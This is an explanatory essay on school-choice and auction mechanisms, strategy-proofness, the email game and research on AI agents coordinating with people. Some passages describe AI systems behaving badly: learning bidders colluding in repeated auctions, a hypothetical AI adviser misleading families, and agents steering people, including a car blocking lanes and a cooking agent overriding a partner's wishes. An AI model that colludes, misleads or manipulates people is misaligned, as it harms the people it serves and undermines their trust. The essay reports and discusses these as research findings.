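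Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962, assigns seats provisionally. Each child applies to her first choice, and each school holds the applicants with the highest priority. A child who is turned away applies to the next school on her list. That school compares her with the children it is already holding and may drop one of them to make room. Seats become final only when there are no more rejections.

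Suppose schools A, B and C have one seat each, and Ana, Nina and Sofia all prefer A to B and B to C. Ana has the highest priority at A, and Nina has higher priority than Sofia at B. The families of Ana and Nina are naive and list the schools in their true order of preference. Sofia's family is sophisticated and has worked out that she can't get into A.

| Rule | Sofia's list | Ana gets | Nina gets | Sofia gets |
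|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule | A, B, C | A | B | C |
| Old rule | B, A, C | A | C | B |
| Deferred acceptance | A, B, C | A | B | C |
| Deferred acceptance | B, A, C | A | B | C |

Under the old rule, Sofia can take B in the first round because nobody else has listed it first. When Nina's second choice is considered, the seat is already gone, so her priority there doesn't help her. Under deferred acceptance, Sofia holds B only until A rejects Nina, who then applies to B and displaces Sofia.

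The trick works because Nina's family is naive. If they had also listed B first, Nina's priority would have won her the seat. Pathak and Sönmez (2008) proved a general version of this in *Leveling the Playing Field*. In equilibrium, the old rule produces the same assignments as if naive children had lost their priority to sophisticated ones at every school except their own first choice. Sophisticated families do at least as well in their best equilibrium as they would under deferred acceptance. Other equilibria can exist, but in simulations with Boston's data, the choice between them affected fewer than one child on average, out of roughly 3,000 in a grade.

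If all families were sophisticated, they would all do at least as well under deferred acceptance, so nobody would have reason to defend the old rule. But at a public hearing in Boston in June 2005, the leader of the West Zone Parents Group said, "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources". The group had about 180 members and met regularly to discuss how to fill in the lists. Pathak and Sönmez showed that when a naive family becomes sophisticated, it may gain, but families who were already sophisticated never do. A group like this therefore has little reason to share its advice with outsiders.

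### How Boston's families played

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006) found in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* that many of the lists parents submitted under the old rule were probably strategic. The city's own guide advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance at their "first choice". In the 2001–02 school year, between 77 and 86 percent of children, depending on the grade, got the school they had listed first, but those figures probably overstated how many got the school they most wanted.

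At the Lyndon, a popular elementary school, 151 families listed it first and only 45 listed it second. First-choice applicants outnumbered the seats, so listing it second was pointless, and most families seem to have known that. Families made this mistake more often with schools that took children from the whole city. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats and was the first choice on 618 lists. It was the second choice on another 536, although none of those children could get in that way. One possible reason is that parents learn about local schools from neighbours with older children, but have nobody to ask about a school across town.

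Such mistakes left some children without a place at any school they had listed. At the kindergarten entry grade, 391 children listed two oversubscribed schools at the top and had only a lottery number in their favor at the first. Of these, 29 percent got none of the schools on their list. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also looked at 159 children in that grade who had listed at least two schools and received none. If each had removed the oversubscribed schools from the top of the list while the other families changed nothing, 64 percent would have got a school they had listed. Removing one school would usually have been enough. Unassigned children ended up in schools with lower test scores than the ones they had asked for.

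School officials gave several reasons for the change, and fairness seems to have mattered most. They wrote that the new rule would level the playing field by "diminishing the harm done to parents who do not strategize". It would also let them give every family the same simple advice and learn which schools people really wanted, which they needed to know to plan bus routes and redraw school zones.

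The new rule had a political drawback. When the researchers ran the old lists through deferred acceptance, the share of kindergarten children who got their listed first choice fell from 77.9 to 73.7 percent. Many of the old first choices were schools that families had settled for, so the lower figure isn't evidence that families would be less satisfied.

### Naive families who do better under the old rule

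Even in Pathak and Sönmez's model, a naive child can gain from the old rule at another naive child's expense. If her favourite school is one that others rank second, she goes ahead of them there, even if they have higher priority.

In 2011, Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda objected more broadly that when many children have equal priority, the old rule lets families show how strongly they care about a school, and naive families can benefit from sophisticated families' choices. Suppose all three children rank A, B, C, but nobody has priority at any school and a lottery breaks ties. Ana and Nina care mostly about A, while Sofia would be nearly as happy with B.

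| | Value of A, B and C | Average under deferred acceptance | Average under the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Nina, each | 10, 2, 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Sofia | 10, 9, 0 | 6.3 | 9 |

Under deferred acceptance, each child has an equal chance at each school. Under the old rule, Sofia's family lists B first and she is certain to get it. Ana and Nina then each have an even chance of A instead of one in three, though the loser goes to C. All three gain on average. But if Nina had also valued B at 9, her average would have fallen from 6.3 under deferred acceptance to 5 under the old rule.

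Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, studied large markets where many students share the same priority. They found that both naive and sophisticated students are split, with many in each group preferring the old rule and many preferring deferred acceptance. Some groups may benefit from being naive, as long as others know they are, much as the stubborn driver in Chicken benefits from a machine that can identify her.

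Boston's priorities were coarse in this way, with lotteries inside each category, so the theorem about sophisticated families does not prove that naive ones lost overall. The better evidence of harm is the children who got no school on their lists but could have got one with a small change to those lists. England outlawed a similar rule in 2007. Others have kept it, and *Best Response Dynamics in the Boston Mechanism* (2024) cites studies of the rule or its variants in Chinese college admissions and in schools in Charlotte, Beijing and Barcelona.

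### Why predicting others stops paying

Under the old rule, a family had to guess how many others would list each school first. If other families avoided a popular school because they expected a crowd, a family that thought one step further could get a place by listing it first. Under deferred acceptance, even a family that saw every other list in advance could do no better than to submit its true ranking.

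A sealed-bid second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, has the same property. Suppose an item is worth $10 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is $8, a bid of $10 wins the item for $8, and any other winning bid would cost her the same. If the highest rival bid is $12, she could win only by paying $2 more than the item is worth to her. Bidding $10 is therefore never worse than bidding any other amount.

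A machine gains no advantage here from modeling the other bidders perfectly, though it could gain one from knowing more about the item, such as whether a painting is genuine. A dominant strategy removes the need to predict what others will do, but a bidder still has to know what she wants and what it is worth to her.

### Safe rules that people misplay

People often miss dominant strategies. Most players of the two-person guessing game do not choose 0, and many bidders in second-price auctions do not bid their true value. Economists call a rule strategy-proof if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed an explanation for these mistakes based on whether a strategy is obviously dominant, meaning that its worst possible result is at least as good as the best possible result of any alternative, starting from the point where the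 two diverge.

An ascending clock auction passes this test. The price rises until only one bidder is left, who pays the price at that moment. Suppose the item is worth $10 to a bidder and the price is $7. Quitting gains her nothing, and staying until $10 gains her nothing at worst. Above $10 she can't gain by staying, so she never needs to think about the other bidders.

The sealed-bid version fails the test. A bid of $11 might win the item for $5, while a bid of $10 might win nothing. To see that $11 is never better, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each thing the others might do, and many people find this hard.

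Li tested the idea with 144 people in groups of four. Each group played ten rounds of a standard auction, then ten of an unfamiliar one in which the winner had to beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to $3. In a third game, players had priority numbers and shared out four money prizes. In one version they each submitted a ranking of the prizes, and in the other they took turns to pick. The auction figures are the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value. The prize figures are the share of games in which a group failed to reach the outcome that dominant strategies would produce.

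| Game | Rounds | Sealed bids or rankings | Clock or turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard auction | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard auction | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| Unfamiliar auction | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |
| Sharing out prizes | 1–5 | 43% | 8% |
| Sharing out prizes | 6–10 | 29% | 7% |

The sealed-bid errors were larger than the profit at stake, since the winner of a standard auction would have made about $4 if everyone had bid correctly. Higher stakes did not reduce mistakes much. When another 404 people shared out prizes once, for twelve times as much money, 40 percent of the groups using rankings missed the right outcome, compared with 8 percent of those taking turns. The most common mistake was to rank the second-best prize first. Sofia's family would have been right to do something similar under Boston's old rule, but in this experiment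 it could only lose people money.

People seem to make these errors because they have trouble seeing that a strategy is dominant. Shallow reasoning about others does not explain the errors. Li points out that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models both predict that people will play a dominant strategy, because it is the best response to any belief about what others will do.

In auctions, the feedback bidders receive may help them more than the clock itself. In *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions*, Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch replicated the same comparison with Li's materials. They found no significant effect from bidding step by step and attributed nearly all of the difference to feedback. If they are right, a sealed-bid auction with a better display might work about as well as a clock auction. Their replication covered the auctions, so it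 does not explain the large difference in the prize game.

Telling people that honesty is safe leads more of them to bid truthfully, but many still don't. In *The net effect of advice on strategy-proof mechanisms*, Masuda, Mikami and colleagues (2022) found that 20 percent of bidders in a second-price style auction for several units bid truthfully without advice, and 47 percent did with it.

Some bidders may also doubt that the auctioneer will follow the rules, sometimes with good reason. If the sealed bids in a second-price auction are $100 and $60, a dishonest auctioneer can claim that the second bid was $99, and the winner can't tell. In a clock auction, an auctioneer who pretends that a rival is still bidding risks losing the sale, because the real bidder could quit at any moment. *Credible Mechanisms* (Akbarpour and Li, 2018) shows that, under standard assumptions, the ascending auction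 is the only strategy-proof auction that maximises revenue, makes only winners pay, and gives the auctioneer no incentive to cheat. That incentive matters more when the auctioneer is a company's software and the bidders can't see each other.

### Machines as bidders

Language models seem to have some of the same trouble as people. In *Learning from Synthetic Labs* (2025), Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4 models as bidders. The models bid closer to the theoretical prediction when the auction was obviously strategy-proof. Those models are old, and a current one may well recognise a second-price auction at once. Testing new models on unfamiliar rules, as Li did with people, would be more useful.

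Simpler learning programs raise a different problem, collusion, when they bid against each other repeatedly. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which such programs learned to collude more often in first-price auctions, where the winner pays her own bid, than in second-price ones. A bidder in a first-price auction needs to beat the others by only one bid increment, which makes it easier for programs to return to low bids after one of them has experimented. Bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy in a single second-price auction, but not necessarily in a long series against the same rivals, because bidders can reward or punish each other later.

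### Should the rules exploit wrong beliefs?

An organiser seldom knows what participants believe about each other. In *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris asked what an organiser can achieve regardless of those beliefs. When people know what each outcome is worth to them and the organiser can add or remove money freely, the organiser can achieve only what is possible with dominant strategies. If the payments must balance, more may be possible.

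An organiser who does know that people reason in levels could use their mistakes. Suppose two bidders each value an item at somewhere between $60 and $100, with every value equally likely. The seller runs a second-price auction but charges each of them $15 to enter. Once inside, a bidder should still bid her true value, but whether to enter depends on what she expects from her rival. A level-1 bidder with value v expects a random bid between $0 and $100, so she expects the auction to be worth

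v²/200

to her. This is at least $18, so she always pays the fee. But her rival thinks the same way, enters and bids a true value of at least $60. The auction is really worth $6.67 to each of them on average, and each loses $8.33. The seller collects about $103, more than the item could be worth to either bidder. A level-2 bidder, who expects her rival to enter and bid honestly, would pay the fee only if her value were about $95 or more.

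Economists disagree about whether to design for such beliefs. Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano showed in *Level-k Mechanism Design* (2019) that a rule that has to work at every level of reasoning must meet almost the same conditions as one designed for equilibrium players. On this view, an organiser can mostly ignore limits on how deeply people reason. Crawford argued in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2021) that a rule for trade between a buyer and a seller can sometimes produce more gains by using their predictable mistakes about each other.

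Unlike the seller with the entry fee, Crawford aims to help both traders, but both designs depend on a good estimate of how people reason. A person's depth of reasoning changes from game to game, and people may learn. A design that works because everyone is level 1 could also fail once some people let an AI agent decide for them. Ignoring depth seems safer when a strategy-proof rule exists and has only small drawbacks.

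### What strategy-proof rules cost

Many problems have no good strategy-proof rule. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when a vote can have three or more outcomes and people may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is to let one person decide. This result does not apply to assigning school places because each family cares only about its own child's seat.

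Trade is another hard case. Suppose a seller would part with an item for $40 and a buyer values it at $60. The organiser can charge the buyer the seller's stated cost, $40, and pay the seller the buyer's stated value, $60. Honesty is then a dominant strategy for both, and they trade whenever the buyer values the item more, but the organiser loses $20. Tacchetti and colleagues review neural networks for the opposite problem in auctions, which is to return as much of the money collected as possible without giving bidders a reason to lie. The resulting formulas may be hard to follow, and Li's results suggest that bidders could misplay a rule they don't understand, even if honesty is their best strategy.

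Deferred acceptance can also leave students with places they would rather swap. Suppose Ana now prefers B to A, while Nina and Sofia prefer A to B, and all three put C last. School A ranks Ana, then Sofia, then Nina. School B ranks Nina, then Ana, then Sofia. Deferred acceptance sends Ana to A, Nina to B and Sofia to C. Ana and Nina would both prefer to swap, which would leave Sofia at C. The rule prevents the swap because school A ranks Sofia above Nina.

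Boston considered another strategy-proof rule, top trading cycles, which would let Ana and Nina trade their priorities. A community task force initially recommended it. Superintendent Thomas Payzant chose deferred acceptance, partly because a child's priority at a sibling's school did not seem like something to trade, and partly because the trading rule was harder to explain.

Neither top trading cycles nor deferred acceptance can, in general, be made as easy to understand as a clock auction. Li proved that no obviously strategy-proof version of top trading cycles exists for three or more people, and Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed that none exists for deferred acceptance under some school priorities. In auctions where several items can substitute for one another and bidders' values are independent, some obviously strategy-proof rule still always achieves at least half of the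 best possible expected value.

### Changing what people ask for

A strategy-proof rule takes people's wishes as given, so someone can still gain by persuading a rival, even when predicting her would not help. In the first example, Sofia could not get B by changing her own list, but she could get it if Nina's changed. If someone convinced Nina's family that C was better than B, they would honestly list A, C, B, and Nina would go to C and Sofia to B. Similarly, in a second-price auction, a bidder who convinces the others that a painting is probably a fake will get it for less.

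An AI adviser could also give a family bad advice about the rule without trying to change which schools they prefer. It might tell Nina's parents to put a "safe" school first, which was sensible before 2005 but can only hurt them now. This lie is easier to counter than the one about school C, because the district can tell every family that it is best to list schools in their true order of preference. There is no such general answer about which school is better.

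In September 2005, Payzant advised families to visit schools and talk to principals, teachers and other parents instead of working out their odds. Families who ask an AI adviser could all rely on the same source. A district could look for undue influence by comparing the school lists of families who used a particular adviser with those of similar families who did not, ideally after offering the adviser to some of them at random. A difference alone would not prove manipulation, since good information changes lists too. The district would also need to check whether the adviser's claims about the schools were true and who had paid for the adviser.

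## Coordination when only one side models the other

A strategy-proof rule lets people ignore what others will do, but no such rule helps two people who meet in a narrow corridor. Both want to get past, and each has to predict which way the other will step. In theory, acting together can require common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that people can fail to coordinate when this chain is long but finite, even if they would have succeeded with common knowledge.

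### Two generals and an unreliable email

Two generals in different places must each decide whether to attack an enemy, who is equally likely to be weak or strong. The table shows one general's payoffs, which come from Strzalecki's *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs* (2014) and differ slightly from Rubinstein's.

| | Enemy weak, other general attacks | Enemy weak, other holds back | Enemy strong |
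|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the enemy is weak, a general who thinks the other general will attack with probability p expects a payoff of p − 2(1 − p) from attacking. This is positive only if p is more than two-thirds.

Only the first general learns whether the enemy is weak. If the enemy is weak, her computer automatically emails the second general's computer, which sends back a confirmation. Her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, say 1 percent. The exchange stops when one does, so the computers send 100 messages on average. Each general sees only how many messages their own computer has sent.

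If both generals are fully rational and know it, they never attack:

1. If the enemy is strong, the first general holds back.
2. If the second general hears nothing, the enemy is almost certainly strong, since the only other possibility is that the first message got lost. He holds back.
3. Suppose the first general has sent one message and heard nothing. Either her message got lost or his reply did. Her message is slightly more likely to be the lost one (50.25 percent), because he could reply only if it arrived. If it got lost, he holds back, by step 2. The chance that he attacks is therefore below half, and she needs two-thirds. She holds back.
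4. Suppose the second general has received one message and nothing since. His reply probably got lost, in which case she holds back, by step 3. So he holds back too.

The same reasoning applies to any number of messages. Both generals still hold back after a thousand confirmations, even though each knows that the enemy is weak, knows that the other knows it, and so on for hundreds of layers.

The confirmations cause the trouble. If the second computer never replied, the first general would be 99 percent sure that her one message had arrived. If the second general attacks whenever he hears from her, as he has good reason to, attacking would be worth 0.99 − 0.02 = 0.97 to her. This works as long as fewer than a third of messages get lost, though both holding back remains an equilibrium. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* similarly emphasizes how people communicate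 and how reliable the channel is, given the payoffs, rather than the number of layers of knowledge. But small changes to the story don't always help. *Faulty Communication* found that Rubinstein's result still holds with more realistic timing of the messages and with more than two players.

### How limited depth can help

Rubinstein doubted that real people would behave like his generals. Strzalecki showed that players who reason only a few steps can avoid the problem, provided they also think others reason less than they do.

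Suppose a level-0 general always attacks. A level-1 first general attacks if the enemy is weak, and a level-1 second general attacks if he has received a message. Now suppose the first general is level 2 and has heard nothing back. If her message got lost, a level-0 partner will attack anyway but a level-1 partner won't. She should attack if she thinks less than about 66 percent of partners are level 1.

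In a cognitive hierarchy with an average of 1.5 steps, a level-2 player believes that 60 percent of partners are level 1. She therefore puts the chance that her partner attacks at 1 − 0.60 × 0.5025, or 70 percent, which is just enough for her to attack. A level-3 player believes that 72 percent of partners are above level 0, which lowers her estimate to 64 percent, so she waits for a reply.

Fewer than one in five first generals are at level 3 or above, so a second general who has received one message can be at least 90 percent sure that the first general will attack, and he attacks whatever his own level. A cautious first general who receives one reply therefore attacks too, so one message and one reply are enough for generals at every level to attack.

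In the plain level-k model, where each player thinks the other is exactly one level below, the number of messages a player needs before attacking keeps rising with the player's level. A level-10 first general would wait for five replies. Limits on reasoning are therefore not enough to make everyone attack after the same number of messages. Strzalecki also proved that some players can reason without limit, as long as they make up less than a third of the population and know their share.

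The result depends heavily on what level-0 players do. If they choose at random, and so attack half the time, a level-1 player doesn't attack, and neither do players at higher levels. Strzalecki shows that the cooperative result requires level-0 players to attack more than two-thirds of the time, or at least to attack after enough messages. The theory doesn't explain why they would, although attacking might be the natural response to a message that says the enemy is weak.

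In 2003, Colin Camerer described an experiment with a version of this game, and Strzalecki summarises the results. In the early rounds, very few people held back from attacking, and nobody did after six or more messages. With practice, however, people wanted more and more messages before attacking, and eventually more than the experiment allowed. The benefit of shallow reasoning didn't last, perhaps because people started to think further ahead or noticed that others were doing so.

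A machine that reasons without limit can do well in this game if it knows that its human partner doesn't. It only needs to know that the person will attack after the first message, and then attack too. Two such machines, each certain that the other also reasons without limit, would never attack.

### Matching a habit and earning trust

Suppose a person and an AI each choose left or right, and both earn a point if they choose the same side. The person goes left 80 percent of the time. An AI that knows this can always go left and match her 80 percent of the time, even if she has no idea what it will do. Another person with the same habit who could not predict her would match her only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 percent of the time. The AI's accurate model of the person therefore helps them both, even without common knowledge.

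Prediction works so well here because the person has nothing to lose, but in a stag hunt she has something to lose. She and the AI each hunt either a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 2 to whoever hunts it. A stag is worth 3 to each hunter if both hunt it, and nothing to one who hunts it alone. These are the generals' payoffs against a weak enemy, with 2 added to each payoff, so she should hunt the stag only if she is more than two-thirds sure that the AI will.

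If a person thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the AI will hunt stag, she hunts hares. An AI that predicts her choice perfectly hunts hares too, so each gets 2 when they could have had 3 by hunting stag together. Because the AI always acts on its prediction, it gives her no reason to raise her estimate.

To do better, the AI has to change what she expects. Suppose she judges it by its record, with the same kind of formula that one of the deceptive trivia assistants used to estimate trust. If she sees it hunt the stag n times, her belief that it will do so again is

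(1 + n)/(2 + n)

After one stag hunt, her belief is exactly two-thirds. After two, it is three-quarters, and she joins in. By then the AI has given up 2 in each of two rounds, and it needs four rounds of shared stags to recover the loss. If machines have failed to cooperate with her four times before, the formula becomes (1 + n)/(6 + n), and the AI must hunt stag alone ten times before she joins in, giving up 20 in total. People often cooperate less when they know their partner is a machine, so low initial trust may be common.

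A promise from the AI would take less effort. It would also be fairly believable in this game, because an AI that planned to hunt hares would gain nothing by persuading her to hunt the stag.

### Why copies make poor training partners

Most experiments on how machines coordinate with people use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Every delivery earns them both the same reward. They can easily get in each other's way, and in some kitchens neither can make a soup alone.

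Programs trained through self-play, which means practising against copies of themselves, had already beaten experts at Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains why this method can fail in a cooperative game. In a competitive game, a program that plans for a perfect opponent can only benefit from the opponent's mistakes. In the paper's example, it expects a payoff of 3 and gets 7. When a program plans for a perfect partner in a cooperative game, the partner's mistakes hurt them both. In the example, the program aims for an outcome worth 8 to each of them and gets 1.

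Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing a cooking game in five kitchens, trained a network to imitate them, and then trained an agent to play with that network. Sixty people recruited online each played all five kitchens, either with this agent or with one of two agents that had trained only with other programs. The agent trained with the imitation network scored significantly higher overall. It scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of the other two agents in the rest. In some cases it did better with people than people did with each other.

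The agents trained with programs had rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, self-play agents used only one and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they moved as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the imitation learned to use both pots and could either keep to its route or yield.

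A poor model of people may be worse than none if an agent treats it as exact. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a planning program got stuck in loops when its model of its partner was slightly wrong. The agent trained with an imitation of human players was less fragile, but its advantage was smallest in the two kitchens where the imitation was least accurate.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind asked whether an agent needs data on people to work with them. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they trained 32 agents separately through self-play and kept three versions of each, from the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to cook with all 96 versions. The separate agents had picked up different habits, and the early versions stood in for beginners.

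Each of 114 people played 20 one-minute games with various agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made significantly more deliveries than teams with any of the main alternatives, including an agent trained with a model that imitated people. People also preferred it as a partner. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

The variety in skill was important. In a test with a simulated person, average deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues removed the early and middle versions from training. Their comparison put human data at a disadvantage, though, because the model imitating people learned from only part of a set of five recorded games per kitchen. Carroll and colleagues had thought it unlikely that their own agent benefited from meeting a wider range of situations rather than from learning about people. Strouse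 and colleagues' results make that explanation more plausible.

Training partners who all want the highest score don't represent everyone a machine might meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a cook who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. An agent trained through Fictitious Co-Play had learned many ways to cook onion soup, but not that a partner might want something else. It ignored what the cook was doing and added onions, which made the soup worthless.

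Another method, CoMeDi, trained an agent with partners that had deliberately different habits. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), the CoMeDi agent was the only one to score higher with people in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did, though the result was barely statistically significant.

### New partners in new kitchens

The earlier agents trained in the same kitchens where they later worked with people, but a household robot could not train in every home. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained their agent with many partners in many computer-generated kitchens, then tested it in kitchens it had not trained in. They also trained it to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later. Since that depends partly on where the partner goes, the agent also had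 to learn something about the partner.

Seventy-three people each played one game with each of six agents, in random order, in one of two kitchens. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, which included Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The result is strong because four of the other five agents had trained in the test kitchens, but each game lasted only 200 moves.

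The agent predicted people's movements better than chance. Its predictions were more accurate when the game was going well, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a sign that skilled people are easier to predict. People may also move more predictably when their partner is cooperating well.

The researchers could estimate a partner's skill from the agent's internal state, and the people rated most skilled this way reported the most experience with Overcooked. The estimates matched reported experience only loosely, but the agent does seem to act on something like them. For example, when the upper pot has two onions and the nearer pot has one, an agent with a well-trained AI partner usually drops its onion in the nearer pot and leaves the rest to the partner. If the partner is poorly trained, the agent walks to the upper pot to make sure that at least one soup gets started.

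Without the prediction task, the agent scored lower when paired with other AI agents. This is the most direct evidence that prediction helped, and it would be stronger if the researchers had repeated the comparison with people. They also say that the agent tracks a partner's general skill but not specific intentions, so its model of the partner is still shallow.

Longer games would show more about adaptation. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes a human study with four-minute games, a length chosen partly to give agents time to adjust to a partner's strategy. Its agent, TALENTS, groups strategies into types and works out which type its partner is using.

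### Shared conventions in Hanabi and Diplomacy

The cooks in Overcooked can see everything, but players in the cooperative card game Hanabi see everyone's cards except their own and have to rely on a limited number of truthful hints. Self-play agents invent private codes. Carroll and colleagues note that one group learned to say "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was safe to play, which no person would guess.

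In 2021, Brandon Cui and colleagues used level-k training to avoid such codes. Their level-0 player acted at random. A listener can learn nothing from a random player's hint beyond its literal meaning, so a level-1 agent learns to take hints literally. A level-2 agent then learns to give hints that help a literal listener, and later levels build on this. The agents worked well with separately trained partners and with a program that imitated people, but the researchers did not test them with real people.

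Extra levels of reasoning can make a player lose a guessing game, but here they gave agents that had never met a shared way to interpret each other. The starting point mattered more than the number of levels, as it did for Strzalecki's generals. If two designers started from different level-0 players, their agents could end up with incompatible conventions.

The board game Diplomacy mixes cooperation with conflict. Seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, so an ally's promise may be false. In 2021, researchers at Meta trained a program from scratch, using no human games, to play a version without messages. Its strategy was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games, which shows that two programs can each play sensibly with programs trained the same way and still fail to cooperate with each other.

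Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, took human play as its starting point. It predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation, then looked for better moves of its own, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

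This score doesn't show how much Cicero gained from understanding people, because Cicero was also a strong tactician. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that Cicero relied mainly on strategy and that people were still better at persuasion and deception.

### When the person adapts too

A person who plays with a machine usually learns about it, even if its designers treat her habits as fixed. Carroll and colleagues saw people start with no model of the inflexible agents, then work out their routes and keep out of their way. The agents, which had been trained with other programs, therefore did less badly with real people than with a simulated person, who could not learn.

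This makes a fixed model outdated. Suppose the AI has recorded 100 choices by the person who goes left 80 percent of the time, and she then starts going right 80 percent of the time. If the AI picks her most common choice over the whole record, it will keep going left for about another 100 rounds and match her in only a fifth of them. If it uses only her last 20 choices, it will switch after about ten rounds, but it will also be more likely to mistake a few odd choices for a new habit.

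Fast learning on both sides can be worse than none. Suppose a person and an AI are trying to pick the same side. She went left last time, the AI went right, and each now copies the other's last choice. She goes right, the AI goes left, and they continue to miss each other as long as both keep copying. If the AI repeats its choice while she copies, they match in the next round. But if she always repeats hers, the AI has to copy her. To choose between these responses, the AI needs to know how she reacts to a miss as well as where she usually goes. Recordings of people playing with other people may not show how they react to a machine.

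One answer is to train agents with partners who learn. *NestRL* (2026) does this by training agents in nested levels. Higher-level agents learned to move first or test their partner, while lower-level agents learned to wait and follow. Carroll and colleagues suggested a simpler remedy, to keep collecting games between people and the latest agent and retrain the human model on them.

Another answer is to give the person a model of the AI. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of Overcooked in which on-screen arrows show where the AI will probably go next. The player can step out of the AI's way without understanding how it chose its route. In the left-or-right game, a note saying "I always go left" would raise the success rate from 80 to 100 percent.

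People and AIs may also settle into a routine without improving it. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) compared two Overcooked studies. Pairs of people scored more over successive games as they developed a shared strategy. The scores of people paired with an AI stayed flat, even though people increasingly made the deliveries themselves and left the onions to the AI. The AI could already play the game at the start, so there may have been less to improve. It would be useful to know whether the pairs of people eventually outscored the mixed teams.

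### When adapting becomes steering

Once a machine can predict how a person will react, it can choose its own actions for the reaction they will cause. Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues built this into a planner for self-driving cars in 2016. An ordinary planner predicts where other cars will go and stays out of their way, which can leave the car waiting at a junction for a long time. Their planner treats the other driver's path as a response to its own:

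- The driver's response to a plan c is h*(c), the path that is best for her if the car follows c.
- The car chooses the c that is best for itself, given that she will follow h*(c).

The researchers used examples of how people drive to estimate what drivers want. Their method treats the car as the leader and assumes that the driver notices the car's plan and responds well to it.

Some of the car's plans worked like signals, although nobody had programmed it to send them. It merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, and blocked two lanes to move her into a third. At a junction, it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. In a small driving-simulator study, people mostly reacted as planned.

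The car used the same method with different goals when it backed up, which looks polite, and when it blocked lanes, which does not. Suppose that merging now would save the car one second and delay the driver behind it by four. The car would merge if its goal included only its own time but wait if the goal gave the driver's time equal weight, even with the same forecast of how she would brake. Similarly, the two trustees in the investment game, one selfish and one fair, had trained against the same model of people.

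A mistaken forecast is more dangerous on a road than in a kitchen. A driver looking at her phone won't slow down for the car that cuts in. Sadigh and colleagues later had the car edge towards her lane first and use her reaction to judge whether she was paying attention. Drivers can also learn to influence what the car does. Someone who discovers that it always brakes to avoid a crash has the same advantage as the stubborn driver in Chicken.

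Steering can also be the stated aim of a cooperative agent. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, trained an Overcooked agent with a collection of simulated teams, each with a quality score from 0 to 1. At every moment, a predictor estimates how closely recent play resembles each team. The quality of play is the average score weighted by resemblance:

Q = Σ_m (resemblance to team m) × (score of team m)

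During training, the agent earns a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few moves. Suppose three teams have scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 1. If play resembles them in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 percent, Q is 0.48. If the proportions shift to 20, 30 and 50 percent, Q rises to 0.72 and the bonus is based on the difference, 0.24. The agent therefore learns to move its partners towards the habits of successful teams, not just to adapt to what they already do.

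Sheng and Paleja tested the agent with 30 people, in teams of two people and one AI, and report that it improved team performance over the comparison methods. Two people may already have their own routine, so an agent that pushes them towards a different one could disrupt more than it would with a single partner.

People who want the highest score have little reason to object to being steered this way, but the cook who wanted tomato soup would. Her agent would mistake her plan for poor teamwork, and better steering would only get her to the onions sooner. An agent could reduce this risk by checking what its partners want before trying to change what they do, and by showing them what it is trying to get them to do.
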